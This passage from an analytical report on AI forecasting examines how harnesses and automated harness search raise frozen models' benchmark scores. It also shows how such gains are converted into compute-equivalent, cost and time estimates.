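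One detail in Vanian's report counts against the strongest form of the argument. The consultant David Hendrickson said that OpenClaw's users were turning to Chinese models that were cheaper and less powerful than the leading ones, but good enough. If that is right, the leading models had probably been good enough for some time before anyone assembled the parts well enough to show it. That delay would be an overhang, though it would have lasted months rather than years.

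For forecasters, the threshold argument also implies that a system that fails with today's model is worth trying again with each new one. AutoGPT's failure, for example, was good evidence about agents built on GPT-4 but not about agents in general.

### The answers side by side

| Case | Same model without the system | Calls or cost | Automatic verifier | Older model in the same system | Later model alone |
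|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad harness, 2025 | 21% to 38%, against about 83% with it | At least 7 calls per accepted proof; number of runs unknown | No, the model graded its own proofs | Unknown | Probably within a year, on new problems |
| Poetiq on ARC-AGI-2, 2025 | 31%, against 54% with it | $31 per puzzle, up from $0.81 | Partly, the examples in each puzzle | Unknown | Yes, 90.4% about eight months later |
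| Provider adapter on ARC-AGI-3, 2026 | 62.7%, against 99.9% with it (best scores) | About $19,000, down from $26,000 | Partly, the game shows when a level is complete | No, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 38.3% on the public games | Unknown |
| PSI's proof, 2026 | Unknown | Within three days; cost unknown | Yes, Lean | Unknown | Unknown |
| OpenClaw, 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | No | Doubtful, judging by AutoGPT | Does not apply, since a model needs software to act |
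| AutoGPT, 2023 | Unknown | Unknown, but often high for what it achieved | No | Does not apply, since it mostly failed | Does not apply, but later models did better in similar systems |

In each measured success, the model could already do part of the job, with baselines between 21% and 63%. The system could also detect when an attempt had gone wrong, using a grader, worked examples or the next screen of a game. ARC Prize similarly concluded at the end of 2025 that AI could reliably automate tasks if the model had knowledge of the field and the task provided verifiable feedback. PSI's proof fully meets the feedback condition, but its baseline is unknown.

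None of the cases in the table shows a large gain on work that is hard to check. The olympiad result comes closest, because no program can test a proof written in ordinary language. But a proof is much easier to check than a business strategy, because experts largely agree on what counts as an error and can find one by reading line by line, without waiting years to see how things turn out. OpenClaw's users give it messier work, but nobody has measured a jump there.

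This gap in the evidence exists partly because benchmark designers prefer tasks with clear answers, so a large gain on other work could easily go unnoticed. Human graders could look for such gains by comparing the same model's work from two harnesses without knowing which harness produced it, much as they graded the olympiad proofs. Until someone runs such tests, forecasters have reason to expect occasional large jumps where feedback is good and the model is already close to succeeding, but these cases give them no basis for assuming similar jumps in management, policy or the choice of research questions.

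## Automated search for better harnesses

People designed most of the harnesses described so far, and a team can test only a limited number. If a model can write a harness, test it and use the results to write a better one, the number of combinations tried no longer depends on the number of engineers. The strong version of the claim, that harness improvements alone can sustain rapid progress, practically requires this automation, because it may need a rapidly growing number of tests that no human team could keep up with. Automated tests still use compute, so the search must also choose candidates much better than chance would.

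### One round of search

In June 2026, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Harness*, had models improve the harnesses they were running in. Each round has five steps:

1. The model attempts two sets of tasks in the current harness.
2. The system groups the failures on the first set by cause. Two failures belong together only if the checker rejected them for the same reason and the same behaviour led to it.
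3. The same model reads a summary of these groups and proposes several small edits, each aimed at one cause. It never sees the second set, the held-out tasks.
4. The system tests every edit on both sets, and keeps it if the score rises on at least one and falls on neither.
5. The system merges the edits it kept, and the next round starts from the result.

On command-line tasks, for example, the model MiniMax M2.5 often stopped without having written the required output file. One edit added an instruction to create a first version of the file early. Another added a message after 50 tool calls instructing the model to stop repeating a failed approach.

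The starting harness was deliberately minimal, with a short prompt and tools for files and commands. The table shows success rates before and after the search.

| Benchmark | Model | Tasks used to find failures | Held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | MiniMax M2.5 | 43.0% → 50.0% | 40.5% → 61.9% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 15.1% → 36.0% | 23.8% → 38.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | GLM-5 | 47.7% → 57.0% | 42.9% → 57.1% |
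| SWE-bench Verified | MiniMax M2.5 | 51.5% → 58.2% | 34.8% → 40.9% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 20.1% → 42.5% | 18.2% → 39.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified | GLM-5 | 53.7% → 58.2% | 48.5% → 50.0% |
| AppWorld | MiniMax M2.5 | 51.7% → 62.8% | 45.6% → 55.0% |
| AppWorld | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 25.0% → 60.0% | 20.0% → 44.4% |
| AppWorld | GLM-5 | 47.8% → 92.2% | 41.1% → 77.8% |

The largest gain was GLM-5's on AppWorld. It came from two rules: the model had to read every page of a list of records before changing anything, and it had to leave the answer empty when a task asked only for an action.

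The held-out scores are weaker evidence than they look, because the system used them to decide which edits to keep. Terminal-Bench had only 21 held-out tasks, which each model tried twice, so MiniMax's gain of 21 points is nine more successes in 42 attempts. If one round compared four edits that had no effect, the best would on average look up to 8 points better by chance. GLM-5's gain of 37 points on 90 AppWorld tasks is far too large to be explained by selecting lucky results.

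Testing is the main expense. Every candidate needs 128 runs on Terminal-Bench, 200 on SWE-bench and 360 on AppWorld.

### Searching with a full record

Automated search for better harnesses predates 2026. In Automated Design of Agentic Systems (ADAS), from 2024, a "meta-agent" programs new agents and builds on its earlier discoveries. The Darwin Gödel Machine, from 2025, is an agent that modifies its own code, so the improved agent also makes the next round of changes.

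The optimizer that Kim and colleagues used comes from *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, March 2026). It separates the harness designer from the model doing the tasks. The designer was Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6. In the most demanding setting, it read a median of 82 files of earlier candidates' code, scores and logs before each proposal. A typical search tested about 60 harnesses over 20 rounds.

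For text classification with GPT-OSS-120B, 40 candidates were enough to raise average accuracy on unseen test questions from 40.9%, with the best earlier harness, to 48.6%. The new harness also added less than a quarter as much context. Most of the improvement came from LawBench, where accuracy rose from 29% to 45%, while accuracy on USPTO fell by two points. The best candidate reached 56.7% when the designer could read the logs but only 41.3% when it had just code and scores, which is good evidence that such a search does more than try combinations at random.

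### Search against retries

Developers could instead use the same computation to make more attempts at each task. Wang and colleagues compared the two approaches on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, with three models and a budget of five runs per task. Without tests to check the answers, a single attempt in the original harness succeeded 68.2% of the time. Making five attempts and letting the model choose one raised this to 72.3%, while revising the harness lowered it to 67.4%. When the search could use each task's tests, a single attempt in the revised harness succeeded 69.7% of the time, only about two points more than in the original.

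Comparing search with retries at an equal budget is unfair to search in one respect, because retries must be paid for on every new task, while a good harness is paid for once and can then be used on thousands. But this only helps if the harness works on new tasks. When Wang and colleagues searched on 45 tasks, chose a harness on ten more and tested it on the remaining 34, average success was 63.2% both before and after the search. Doubling the budget for Claude Opus 4.6 didn't help either.

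One possible reason, judging from their logs, is that when the system revised the harness for one task at a time, many edits only recorded a fix, such as which version of a program to install. These fixes save time on tasks that the agent could probably have solved anyway, but they seldom help with the hardest ones.

This is hard to reconcile with Self-Harness's gains on nearly the same benchmark. Self-Harness used weaker models, which had more room to improve, and its held-out tasks helped to select the harness. The weaker models can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.4 mini, the weakest model that Wang and colleagues tested, lost 1.4 points on the held-out tasks. *BOXBOX* (2026) adapted their search to making programs run faster, and the resulting harness also did worse than the original on test tasks, speeding programs up 1.28 times compared with 1.44.

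On the ARC-AGI-3 games, where revision did beat retries, much of the gain came from small programs that the agents wrote for themselves. In one game, GPT-5.6 Terra misread the symbols on the screen. When it could revise only its notes, it was still stuck on the second of six levels after 1,415 actions. When it could also write tools, it wrote one to compare the symbols pixel by pixel and finished the game in 256 actions. But the agents revised their harnesses separately for each game, so these results don't show that they can find a harness that works across games.

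### A weak start or a good harness

A search that starts from a bare harness can gain a lot just by adding parts that engineers already use. In *HarnessOpt-Bench*, Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026) had five leading models improve simple harnesses, with three searches per setting, and ran five ready-made harnesses on the same tasks for comparison. The last column below converts the largest average gain from search on each task into a score.

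| Task | Starting harness | Best ready-made harness | Best result of search |
|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeQA, questions about business documents | 34% | 73% | 78% |
| BrowseComp-Plus, research in a fixed collection | 46% | 70% | 76% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 24% | 61% | 45% |
| GAIA | 0% | 51% | 45% |

The search beat the best ready-made harness on two tasks and lost on two, even though nobody had tuned the ready-made ones for these tasks. The starting harness for GAIA was an empty stub that could not score any points. The searches improved weak starting harnesses far more than strong ones.

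Some of the gain came from more retries. In one OfficeQA search, the last three changes Claude Opus 5 made only raised the number of attempts per question from three to six.

*Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, August 2026) found a similar pattern. Nine models each had up to 20 rounds to improve a harness for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which was then tested on 448 unseen tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol's harness raised the overall score from 29.7 to 46.3, close to the 47.5 achieved with a set of human-made harnesses. About four fifths of that gain came from web research, where the original harness had only a command line and GPT-5.6 Sol wrote tools to search the web and read pages. Office work improved by only 3.2 points.

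On general assistant tasks, two of the models' harnesses beat the human-made one by 3 points, or two tasks out of 64. Huang and colleagues chose tasks where changing the harness strongly affects the score, so gains on ordinary work would probably be smaller. These results show that models can rebuild much of what engineers already know how to build. That is useful and cheap, but it is only weak evidence that models can go much further.

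### Do the gains repeat and transfer?

Researchers often run each search only once because of the cost, so a good result may be due to luck rather than the method. *AutoSaddler* (2026) repeated its searches on 112 scenarios from GAIA2, a benchmark for assistants. Its own method scored 60.7% and 58.6% in two independent searches, compared with 51.5% for the default agent. Meta-Harness scored 51.5% and 51.2%, which was consistent but no better than the default. In *Verify Smarter, Evolve Further* (2026), Self-Harness and Meta-Harness did worse than the starting harness in half of 24 cases, by up to about ten points. Both papers proposed competing methods, so the researchers had little reason to tune these two well. Still, the failures show that the original gains don't always carry over to other settings.

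Results also vary between searches that use the same method, as in the three repetitions by Kim and colleagues. In HarnessOpt-Bench, GPT-5.6 Terra running in Codex removed an average of 9% of the failures on BrowseComp-Plus, but the standard error was 11 percentage points, so the true improvement may be zero.

Results are more encouraging for transfer to other models than for transfer to other tasks. One harness that Meta-Harness found for olympiad-level mathematics raised accuracy by an average of 4.7 points on five models not used in the search. The harnesses in HarnessOpt-Bench kept only part of their gain on new models. Huang and colleagues also describe their harnesses as transferable, but they repeated the search for each new model, so their results show that the search method works with several models but not that a finished harness transfers between them.

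*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) cites another search system, Agentic Harness Engineering, whose harness reached 71.9% on SWE-bench Verified and transferred across model families. The gain came from tools, long-term memory and code that intervenes between steps, while changes to the system prompt alone did not help. The system normally also looks for existing harnesses that people have tuned for the benchmark. When Wang and colleagues turned this feature off, they found no gain on new tasks, so some of the system's success may come from borrowing from those harnesses.

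### Where the ability comes from

Part of a gain can come from the model that writes the harness. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, stronger models wrote harnesses to help GPT-5.4-mini answer questions about what characters in a story believe and want. GPT-5.4-mini answered 48.8% correctly by itself, and the larger GPT-5.4 answered 61.9%. With the best harness, written by GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini answered 91.2% correctly.

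In many cases, though, the harness made little use of GPT-5.4-mini. In one harness written by Claude Opus 4.7, ordinary code and fixed rules answered nearly all of the 3,900 questions and got 87.9% right. This hardly counts as a capability gain for the frozen model, since almost any other model could have taken its place in that harness.

GPT-5.4-mini also improved without a stronger model writing its harness. With harnesses it wrote for itself, it averaged 65.6% in one coding product and 70.6% in another, both above the unaided GPT-5.4. But about three fifths of its gain came from BigToM, a test generated from templates, where its score rose from 50% to 98% once it had found the pattern. It gained almost nothing on MuMA-ToM, which relies more on free-form dialogue. Every model that wrote harnesses also received 195 sample questions with answers, so some of the information in the harnesses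 came from those answers.

Strong-to-weak transfer of this kind can't help the best model, so forecasters also need cases where a leading model improves its own harness. In Evo-Bench, GLM-5.2 raised its own score from 38.0 to 48.4, though it also started from the bare harness.

### Do gains compound or flatten?

Gains compound if each improvement makes the next one easier to find. Self-Harness allows for this, because the model proposes edits from inside the harness it has already improved. In Evo-Bench, the designer's own harness stays fixed, so the results can't show compounding. A direct test would run two new searches from the same starting point and on the same budget, one with the designer in its improved harness and the other with the designer in its original harness. If the designer found better harnesses while working in the improved one, the gains would be compounding.

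More of the available evidence suggests that gains flatten as a search continues. Several models in Evo-Bench found a good harness early and then made it worse. GPT-5.6 Sol gained 16.6 points and cost over $500 per search, not counting the cost of running the tests, while DeepSeek V4 Pro gained 9.4 points for less than a dollar. More time did help the two models that Huang and colleagues tried with larger budgets, so a search can also stop too early. But Self-Harness used the most test runs of any method in *Verify Smarter, Evolve Further* and did not get the best results.

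The quality of the proposals seems to matter more than their number. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, the number of times a model tested the harness it was writing had almost no relation to the final score, but when Claude Opus 4.7 reasoned longer while writing, the average score rose from 71.1% to 85.6%. *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (2026) likewise identifies diagnosing failures as the bottleneck, and recommends several independent searches over one long one.

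This is a serious problem for the strong version of the claim. If the limit is the designer's insight rather than the number of tests, more computers won't be enough, and progress will depend on better designers. In Ursekar and colleagues' tests, newer models were generally better designers. Lee and colleagues think their method became practical only after coding agents improved greatly around early 2026. Keeping the model unchanged therefore also limits the designer's insight, unless a better harness can improve it.

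One hypothesis is that gains flatten because each part added to a harness helps less than the one before. Suppose an agent whose harness has *c* parts succeeds 80% × (1 − 0.5^c) of the time. Its success rate is 40% with one part, 60% with two, 70% with three and 75% with four. If each part also lowers the success rate by three percentage points by crowding the model's input, the rate peaks at 63% with four parts and then declines.

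Some evidence fits this hypothesis. According to Barbaste and colleagues, mini-SWE-agent has roughly 100 lines of code, and its reported scores on SWE-bench Verified are in the same range as those of systems a thousand times larger, though the models and dates differ. But results on the ARC-AGI-3 games show the opposite. Letting GPT-5.6 Terra revise its notes added 4.8 points, and letting it write skills and tools as well added another 12.3. Lines of code and numbers of parts are also crude measures of complexity, since one tool that supplies missing information can help more than a thousand lines of instructions. The hypothesis is more plausible for familiar work, where a simple harness already supplies most of what the model needs, than for unfamiliar tasks, where the harness may still lack an important part.

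## Putting the gain in units of compute, cost and time

Forecasts of AI progress mostly use training compute, prices and dates, while studies of harnesses report gains in percentage points on a benchmark. A forecaster therefore has to convert these gains into compute, cost or time, and the conversion rates are usually much less certain than the gains.

### Compute-equivalent gain

The best-known conversion comes from Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They apply it to improvements added after training, in four steps:

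1. Measure the performance *p* of a model with training compute *C*, without the improvement.
2. Measure the performance *p\** of a model with the same training compute, with the improvement.
3. Estimate the training compute *C′* that a model would need to reach *p\** without the improvement.
4. Divide *C′* by *C*. The result is the compute-equivalent gain.

The models should also be compute-optimal, meaning no other split of the same compute between model size and training data would have performed better.

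Step 3 is the hard one, because nobody trains a new model just to measure the gain. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and usually estimated a lower bound. If a small model with the improvement beats a larger one without it, the gain is at least the ratio of their training compute. For example, Google's PaLM models with 62 and 540 billion parameters learned from the same amount of text, so their training compute is roughly proportional to their parameter counts. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, prompting the 62-billion model to reason step by step helped more than moving to the 540-billion model did, so the gain is at least 540/62, or about 9.

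This method can only give ratios between existing models. For example, 26 appears in the results for two unrelated techniques because it is the ratio between two sizes of GPT-3.

Most of the techniques improved benchmark scores more than training with five times the compute would have, and some improved them more than 20 times the compute would have. Fine-tuning, where a technique needed it, typically used less than 1% of the original training compute. These figures are for models from 2020 to 2023 and come from papers whose authors had reason to pick benchmarks on which their technique did well.

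### The gains that needed no training

Many of these techniques change the model's weights. Toolformer, which improves results on some benchmarks as much as using over 20 times the compute would, is a model fine-tuned to call a calculator, a search engine and other tools. The largest gain in the paper's summary, equivalent to over 3,900 times the compute, is for InstructGPT, which OpenAI fine-tuned to follow instructions. Even the verifier that picks the best of 100 mathematics solutions, a gain equivalent to over 26 times the compute, is a fine-tuned copy of the model.

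None of these qualifies as "frozen" in the strict sense. Of the sixteen entries in the paper's summary, only four have a fine-tuning cost of zero, and one of those has no measured gain. The table lists these four and a comparison in which DeepMind's programming system AlphaCode drew more samples from the same weights.

| Change | Gain in training compute | Running cost |
|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting (solved examples in the prompt) | Over 26 times on SuperGLUE, a set of language tests; about 2 on two other benchmarks | 5 to 50 times |
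| Step-by-step prompting | Over 9 times on many benchmarks | About 10 times |
| Tree of Thoughts (a search through partial solutions) | Too little data | About 100 times |
| LATS, an agent | Over 10 times on HumanEval | About 80 times |
| AlphaCode with a million samples instead of a thousand | Over 100 times | About 1,000 times |

LATS (Language Agent Tree Search) has the model try several actions, look at the results and explore the most promising ones further. It samples five options at each of up to eight levels and reflects on each one, which takes up to 8 × 5 × 2 = 80 calls instead of one. On HumanEval's short programming problems, GPT-3.5 in LATS beat GPT-4 with an ordinary few-shot prompt. Davidson and colleagues estimate that this gain is equivalent to a more than tenfold increase in training compute, because GPT-4 probably took about ten times as much compute to train as GPT-3.5,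 though the true ratio isn't public.

They also estimate that LATS was worth about 400 times the compute on HotpotQA, and call this very uncertain. GPT-4 scored 15 points higher than GPT-3.5 there, so they count 15 points as one tenfold increase in compute. LATS scored 39 points higher than the simple ReAct loop:

10^(39/15) ≈ 400

The same calculation would give about 90 if the two models had been 20 points apart instead of 15, and about 8,000 if they had been 10 points apart.

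The figure for step-by-step prompting also depends heavily on the models used to estimate it. The largest PaLM model had too little training data for its size, so scaling up helped less than it should have, and the prompt looked better by comparison. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the estimate with a different family of models, they got between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight datasets. On the eighth, the larger model did worse than the smaller one, so the estimate was meaningless. The new datasets also involved less mathematics, which may explain part of the drop from 9.

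### Paying when the model runs

The frozen-model gains in the table all come with a higher running cost. They largely replace computation during training with computation during use, so whether they are worthwhile depends on how often people use the system.

Suppose training a model costs $50 million, roughly what Davidson and colleagues cite for GPT-4, and one plain answer costs a cent. Training with ten times the compute would cost another $450 million. The larger model would also cost about 3.2 times as much to run, since model size grows roughly with the square root of training compute. An answer would cost 3.2 cents from the larger model and 80 cents from the original model in LATS. If the two are equally good, LATS is cheaper overall for up to about 590 million answers.

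A company serving the public would exceed that number, but someone who needs only a thousand answers would pay $800 for something that otherwise requires a $500 million training run. This is why Davidson and colleagues warn that rules covering only large training runs would miss many capability improvements.

A cost ratio also doesn't show whether the cheaper system did the job. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) describes one model that received the same request for a computer game in two harnesses. As a single agent, it produced a broken game in 20 minutes for $9. In a harness with several agents, it produced a working game in 6 hours for $200. The second harness cost about 22 times as much per attempt, but the two can't be compared on cost per working game because the first didn't produce one.

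### A worked conversion

For a point estimate in place of a lower bound, the forecaster needs to know how fast scores rise with scale. Call the slope *s*: the increase in log-odds that ten times the training compute brings in the old harness. If the new harness raises the log-odds by *g*, then

compute-equivalent gain = 10^(g/s)

Suppose that a new harness lifts a model's accuracy from 40% to 55%:

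g = ln(0.55/0.45) − ln(0.40/0.60) ≈ 0.20 + 0.41 = 0.61

To find the slope, the forecaster runs a smaller model from the same family, with a tenth of the training compute, in the old harness. If it scores 20%, the slope is about 1.0 and the new harness is equivalent to about 4 times the training compute (10^0.61). If it scores 29%, the slope is about 0.5 and the new harness is equivalent to about 16 times the training compute. A nine-point difference in the smaller model's score therefore changes the estimate by a factor of four.

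Errors in the gain also grow when it is converted to compute, because the gain is in the exponent. If the 15-point gain has a margin of error of plus or minus 10 points, the harness is equivalent to using 1.6 to 11 times as much compute at the steeper slope, and 2.6 to 110 times as much at the shallower one.

### What moves the slope

On a benchmark where scale barely helps, almost any harness looks enormous. With a slope of 0.1, the same 15 points would be worth about a million times the compute. Something like this happened with Minerva, a version of PaLM that Google fine-tuned on scientific text. Davidson and colleagues fitted a simple scaling curve and estimated Minerva's gain with and without majority voting, which leaves the weights alone. Dividing one by the other gives the contribution of voting:

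| Benchmark | Fine-tuning alone | Fine-tuning and voting | Factor from voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 5 | 6 | 1.2 |
| MMLU-STEM | 5 | 12 | 2.4 |
| OCWCourses | 67 | 2,400 | 36 |
| MATH | 1,700 | 1,200,000 | about 700 |

Davidson and colleagues consider some of these figures implausibly high and suspect that the fitted curve is wrong. A huge compute-equivalent gain may also mean only that more training was a poor way to improve on that benchmark. Step 3 has no answer when no unaided model can do the task at all, such as reading a file on someone's computer. In such cases, they suggest comparing two agents, which requires a benchmark that both can run on.

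The size of the model matters because the slope and the harness's benefit can both vary with scale. Suppose the slope is 1.0 below a model's training compute and 0.5 above it, and the harness adds 0.61 at every size. Matching the harness by training a larger model would take 16 times the compute. A developer could instead train a smaller model that, with the harness, does as well as the original does without it, but this would reduce training compute by only a factor of 4. Both are reasonable definitions of the gain, and Davidson and colleagues point out that they agree only when the gain is the same at every scale.

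Some evidence suggests that the benefit of training improvements normally depends on scale. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that efficiency rose 6,930-fold between 2012 and 2023. In that estimate, changes whose benefit depends on scale account for a factor of 2,700, and all other changes account for a factor of about 2.6. Harnesses may behave differently, but the gain measured on a small model is weak evidence about the gain on a large one.

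Published scores are a risky source for the slope. Two models with nearly the same pretraining can score differently because of reinforcement learning, as GPT-4o and o3 do, and a line through such models would attribute the difference to compute. The harness may also have changed between scores. Epoch AI significantly upgraded its harness in February 2026, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, so a line through scores from before and after that date already includes some of the gain the forecaster wants to measure. In the same month, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported that the benchmark was increasingly contaminated, meaning that models had seen its tasks in training. If newer and larger models have seen more of these tasks, the slope is too steep and the harness looks less valuable than it is.

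By September 2026, *SWE-bench Verified* had little room left for higher scores. Vals AI's page for the benchmark lists Claude Opus 5 at 97% in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness, so a different harness could add at most three percentage points.

### Why the gains do not multiply

If one change to a harness is worth 4 times the compute and so is another, it is tempting to value the pair at 16. Suppose each of them alone raises accuracy from 40% to 55% on 100 tasks, with a slope of 1.0. Each fixes 15 failures, and the combined gain depends on which ones:

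- If they fix the same 15 tasks, accuracy stays at 55% and the pair is worth 4 times the compute.
- If they share seven of the 15, accuracy reaches 63% and the pair is worth about 9 times.
- If they share none, accuracy reaches 70% and the pair is worth about 18 times.

Parts that depend on each other break the rule in the opposite direction. Making five attempts doesn't help if the harness returns one at random, and a perfect verifier doesn't help if it sees only one attempt, because it can reject a wrong answer but can't replace it. Each part alone has a gain of exactly 1, meaning no improvement. Together, they raise success to 92% on tasks where every attempt has a 40% chance of succeeding.

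Davidson and colleagues expect overlap to be the more common problem, and suspect that the combined gain falls well below the product as more techniques are used on the same task. The product of the three measured gains from frozen prompts and agents in their table is over 2,300, but it counts the benefit of reasoning in steps twice, because LATS already makes the model do this. Davidson and colleagues had too few studies that reported both separate and combined results to estimate how much overlap reduces the combined gain.

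AlphaCode is one system with cumulative results, although most of its techniques involve training. DeepMind added six techniques, one after another, to a model with a billion parameters, and the share of problems solved rose from 6.7% to 12.2%. Three of the six additions lowered the score slightly.

### From price to years

Prices offer a way around training compute. Gundlach and colleagues value their strongest cases, hundredfold savings at equal accuracy, at about two years because they take the price of a fixed level of performance to fall about tenfold a year:

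years = ln(saving) / ln(yearly fall in price) = ln 100 / ln 10 = 2

Someone who switches harness thus gets a price that would otherwise have taken two years to arrive.

The exchange rate comes from an earlier study that shares some of its authors. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, collected the cost of running three benchmarks on models available between April 2024 and November 2025. For each benchmark they fitted

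ln(price) = a + b · (log-odds of the score) + c · (time in years)

so that *c* gives the yearly change in price at a constant score. They used only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. By this measure, prices fell between 5 and 10 times a year.

Cheaper hardware and stronger competition account for part of the fall. To remove the effect of competition, the study looked separately at models with downloadable weights, which any company can host, so that nobody can charge much above cost. After dividing out the falling price of hardware, what remained was about threefold a year, and that is the study's estimate for better algorithms. The later post on harnesses attributes the whole tenfold fall to algorithms, which its own source does not support. The choice of rate makes a large difference to what a hundredfold saving is worth:

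| Rate of price decline | Fall per year | A 100-fold saving in years |
|---|---|---|
| All causes, upper figure | 10 times | 2.0 |
| All causes, lower figure | 5 times | 2.9 |
| Better algorithms only, science questions | 3.2 times (90% interval 1.5 to 6.8) | 3.9 (2.4 to 10.7) |
| All causes, models with the highest science scores | 31 times | 1.3 |
| All causes, models with the lowest science scores | 1.7 times | 8.7 |

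The rate from all causes suits a buyer who wants to know when today's saving would have come anyway, because the buyer benefits equally from a price cut whatever caused it. The rate for algorithms is better for comparing harnesses with other technical progress, and it makes the best harnesses look about twice as valuable as the headline figure does. The conversion hardly works for software repair, the field with the most harness experiments, because the study had only 13 usable data points for SWE-bench Verified. Its interval runs from prices rising by almost half each year to prices falling 32-fold.

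A two-year lead in price is also different from a two-year lead in capability. The comparison covers only accuracy levels that both harnesses reached, so the expensive harness could already do the work. Over the same period, the cost of running the best available model on these benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, because developers used more computation to reach higher scores. A hundredfold saving becomes a capability gain only if spending the saved money on the task raises the success rate, which must be measured separately.

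### Following one model over time

None of these conversions shows how fast harnesses are improving. Gundlach and colleagues state that their leaderboard data cannot show how much harnesses have improved over time. The rate can be measured directly by keeping one model fixed and recording its score as new harnesses appear. If the log-odds rise by *g* over *T* years, harnesses are adding the equivalent of g/(s · T) factors of ten in training compute per year.

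The most dramatic example is GPT-4's improvement on SWE-bench Lite, a selection of 300 easier tasks from SWE-bench. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that GPT-4 solved 2.7% of them (8 tasks) in an early harness built around document retrieval, and 28.3% (85 tasks) in a later one called CodeR. OpenAI presents these as the worst and best scores on the leaderboard and doesn't date them, but SWE-bench first appeared in October 2023 and OpenAI was writing in August 2024, so the improvement took at most ten months.

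Gertler and colleagues repeat this pair and add several others in which one model ran in two harnesses. The last two columns apply the slopes from the worked example and are illustrative, since nobody has measured the slopes for these cases.

| Model and benchmark | Weaker harness | Stronger harness | Gain in log-odds | Worth at slope 1.0 | Worth at slope 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, SWE-bench Lite | 2.7% | 28.3% | 2.65 | 450 times | 200,000 times |
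| Claude Opus 4.5, SWE-Bench Mobile | 2% | 12% | 1.90 | 79 times | 6,300 times |
| GPT-4o, hard CORE-Bench tasks | 6.7% | 21.5% | 1.34 | 22 times | 480 times |
| One model, 169 SWE-bench Verified tasks | 25.4% | 42.6% | 0.78 | 6 times | 36 times |

The largest gains were measured against the weakest baselines. Claude's sixfold improvement was from one task out of 50 to six. GPT-4o's weaker harness was the general-purpose AutoGPT and its stronger one was designed for the benchmark, so the gap between their scores reflects that tailoring more than the passage of time. GPT-4's early score was low mostly because its harness allowed it to do so little. A forecaster who extrapolated GPT-4's ten-month gain would be assuming that developers can keep making gains as large as those from replacing a very limited harness.

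Changes to the benchmark can also look like progress. GPT-4o solved 16% of the original SWE-bench in the best open-source harness that OpenAI tried. In the same harness, it solved 33.2% of SWE-bench Verified, from which OpenAI had removed tasks with vague descriptions or unfair tests. A record that switched from one version to the other would show the score doubling with no change to the model or harness.

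### Thirty-five releases of one harness

*Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026), which Liu and Han cite, provides the most careful record over time. It covers 35 consecutive releases of the harness Qwen Code, Alibaba's command-line coding product, all tested with the same copy of Qwen3-Next-80B. The researchers ran the model on their own server so that no vendor could change it. Each release attempted 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified twice, for 3,500 runs in all.

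The share of tasks solved averaged 30.5% and ranged from 23% to 39%, with no significant trend. One of the earliest releases scored highest. Tokens per task rose from about 391,000 in the first nine releases to about 668,000 in the latest. Newer releases took 18% more turns and sent the model longer instructions, which the model received again on every turn.

Some changes were abrupt. Version 0.1.5, released one day after version 0.1.4, solved the same 26% of tasks but used 52% more tokens, apparently because developers had rewritten the search tools and the format of tool output. Version 0.3.0 used more than twice as many tokens as the release before it and solved 33% of tasks instead of 26%. All of these changes had passed the project's automatic checks, which tested whether the software worked but not how well the agent performed.

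Agreement between the two runs does not rule out chance as the cause of the swings, although Ben Sghaier and colleagues argue that it does. The runs disagreed on 12.3% of tasks, which implies a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points for each release. With that error, the best and worst of 35 equally good releases would typically differ by about 10 points through luck. The observed difference was 16 points, so some releases probably were better than others, but much of the swing may be noise. The study could also have missed a real improvement of a few points over the whole period.

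Its design may also have put the later releases at a disadvantage. Every task had a ten-minute limit, which penalises a harness that takes more turns. Most tasks would take a programmer less than an hour, so any progress on longer work would not show in the score. The developers were also not trying to maximise this score. For example, one of the larger changes in version 0.3.0 added translations of the interface.

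The records for GPT-4 and Qwen Code differ partly because the first tracks a leaderboard and the second tracks a single product. A leaderboard keeps the best result anyone has submitted, so its record improves whenever one of many teams has a good idea or a lucky run and can never fall, whereas a product's record can. The leaderboard is closer to showing the most a frozen model can do, while the product's record is closer to showing what an ordinary user gets from updating. Harnesses may also have improved quickly while they lacked basic tools and slowly afterwards, but one record from 2023–24 and one from 2025–26, with different models and tasks, are too little evidence to establish that.

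### An attempt at a trend

Eli and Joel, working with the risk-assessment group SaferAI, tried to derive a trend from the estimates of Davidson and colleagues. They wanted to know how much more dangerous a model could become after someone releases or steals its weights, as people build better systems around it. Their estimates of the yearly improvement were very rough, and they concluded that the existing data were insufficient. Their estimates also include fine-tuning, so even a precise trend would have overstated how much harnesses improve a strictly frozen model.

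They gave priority to testing how well different techniques combine, and to measuring dangerous capabilities directly instead of through compute-equivalent gains on an average task. Davidson and colleagues had also asked for controlled tests, with one family of models and benchmarks fixed in advance.

A basic version would test three models of different sizes from one family, each in the best harness from each of four successive dates. This would give both the slope and the speed. Running 500 tasks twice per combination would take 12,000 runs, which would cost $12,000 at $1 per run, or $600,000 for long tasks at $50 per run. Even the higher figure is far less than the cost of a large training run.

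## Correcting a forecast without counting gains twice

After converting a harness gain into compute or time, a forecaster still has to decide whether to add all, part or none of it to an existing forecast. The decision depends on what the forecast already includes and whether the gain lasts.

### Three parts of growth

Capability growth, measured in log-odds or in factors of ten of effective compute, has three parts:

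capability growth = model growth + system growth + interaction

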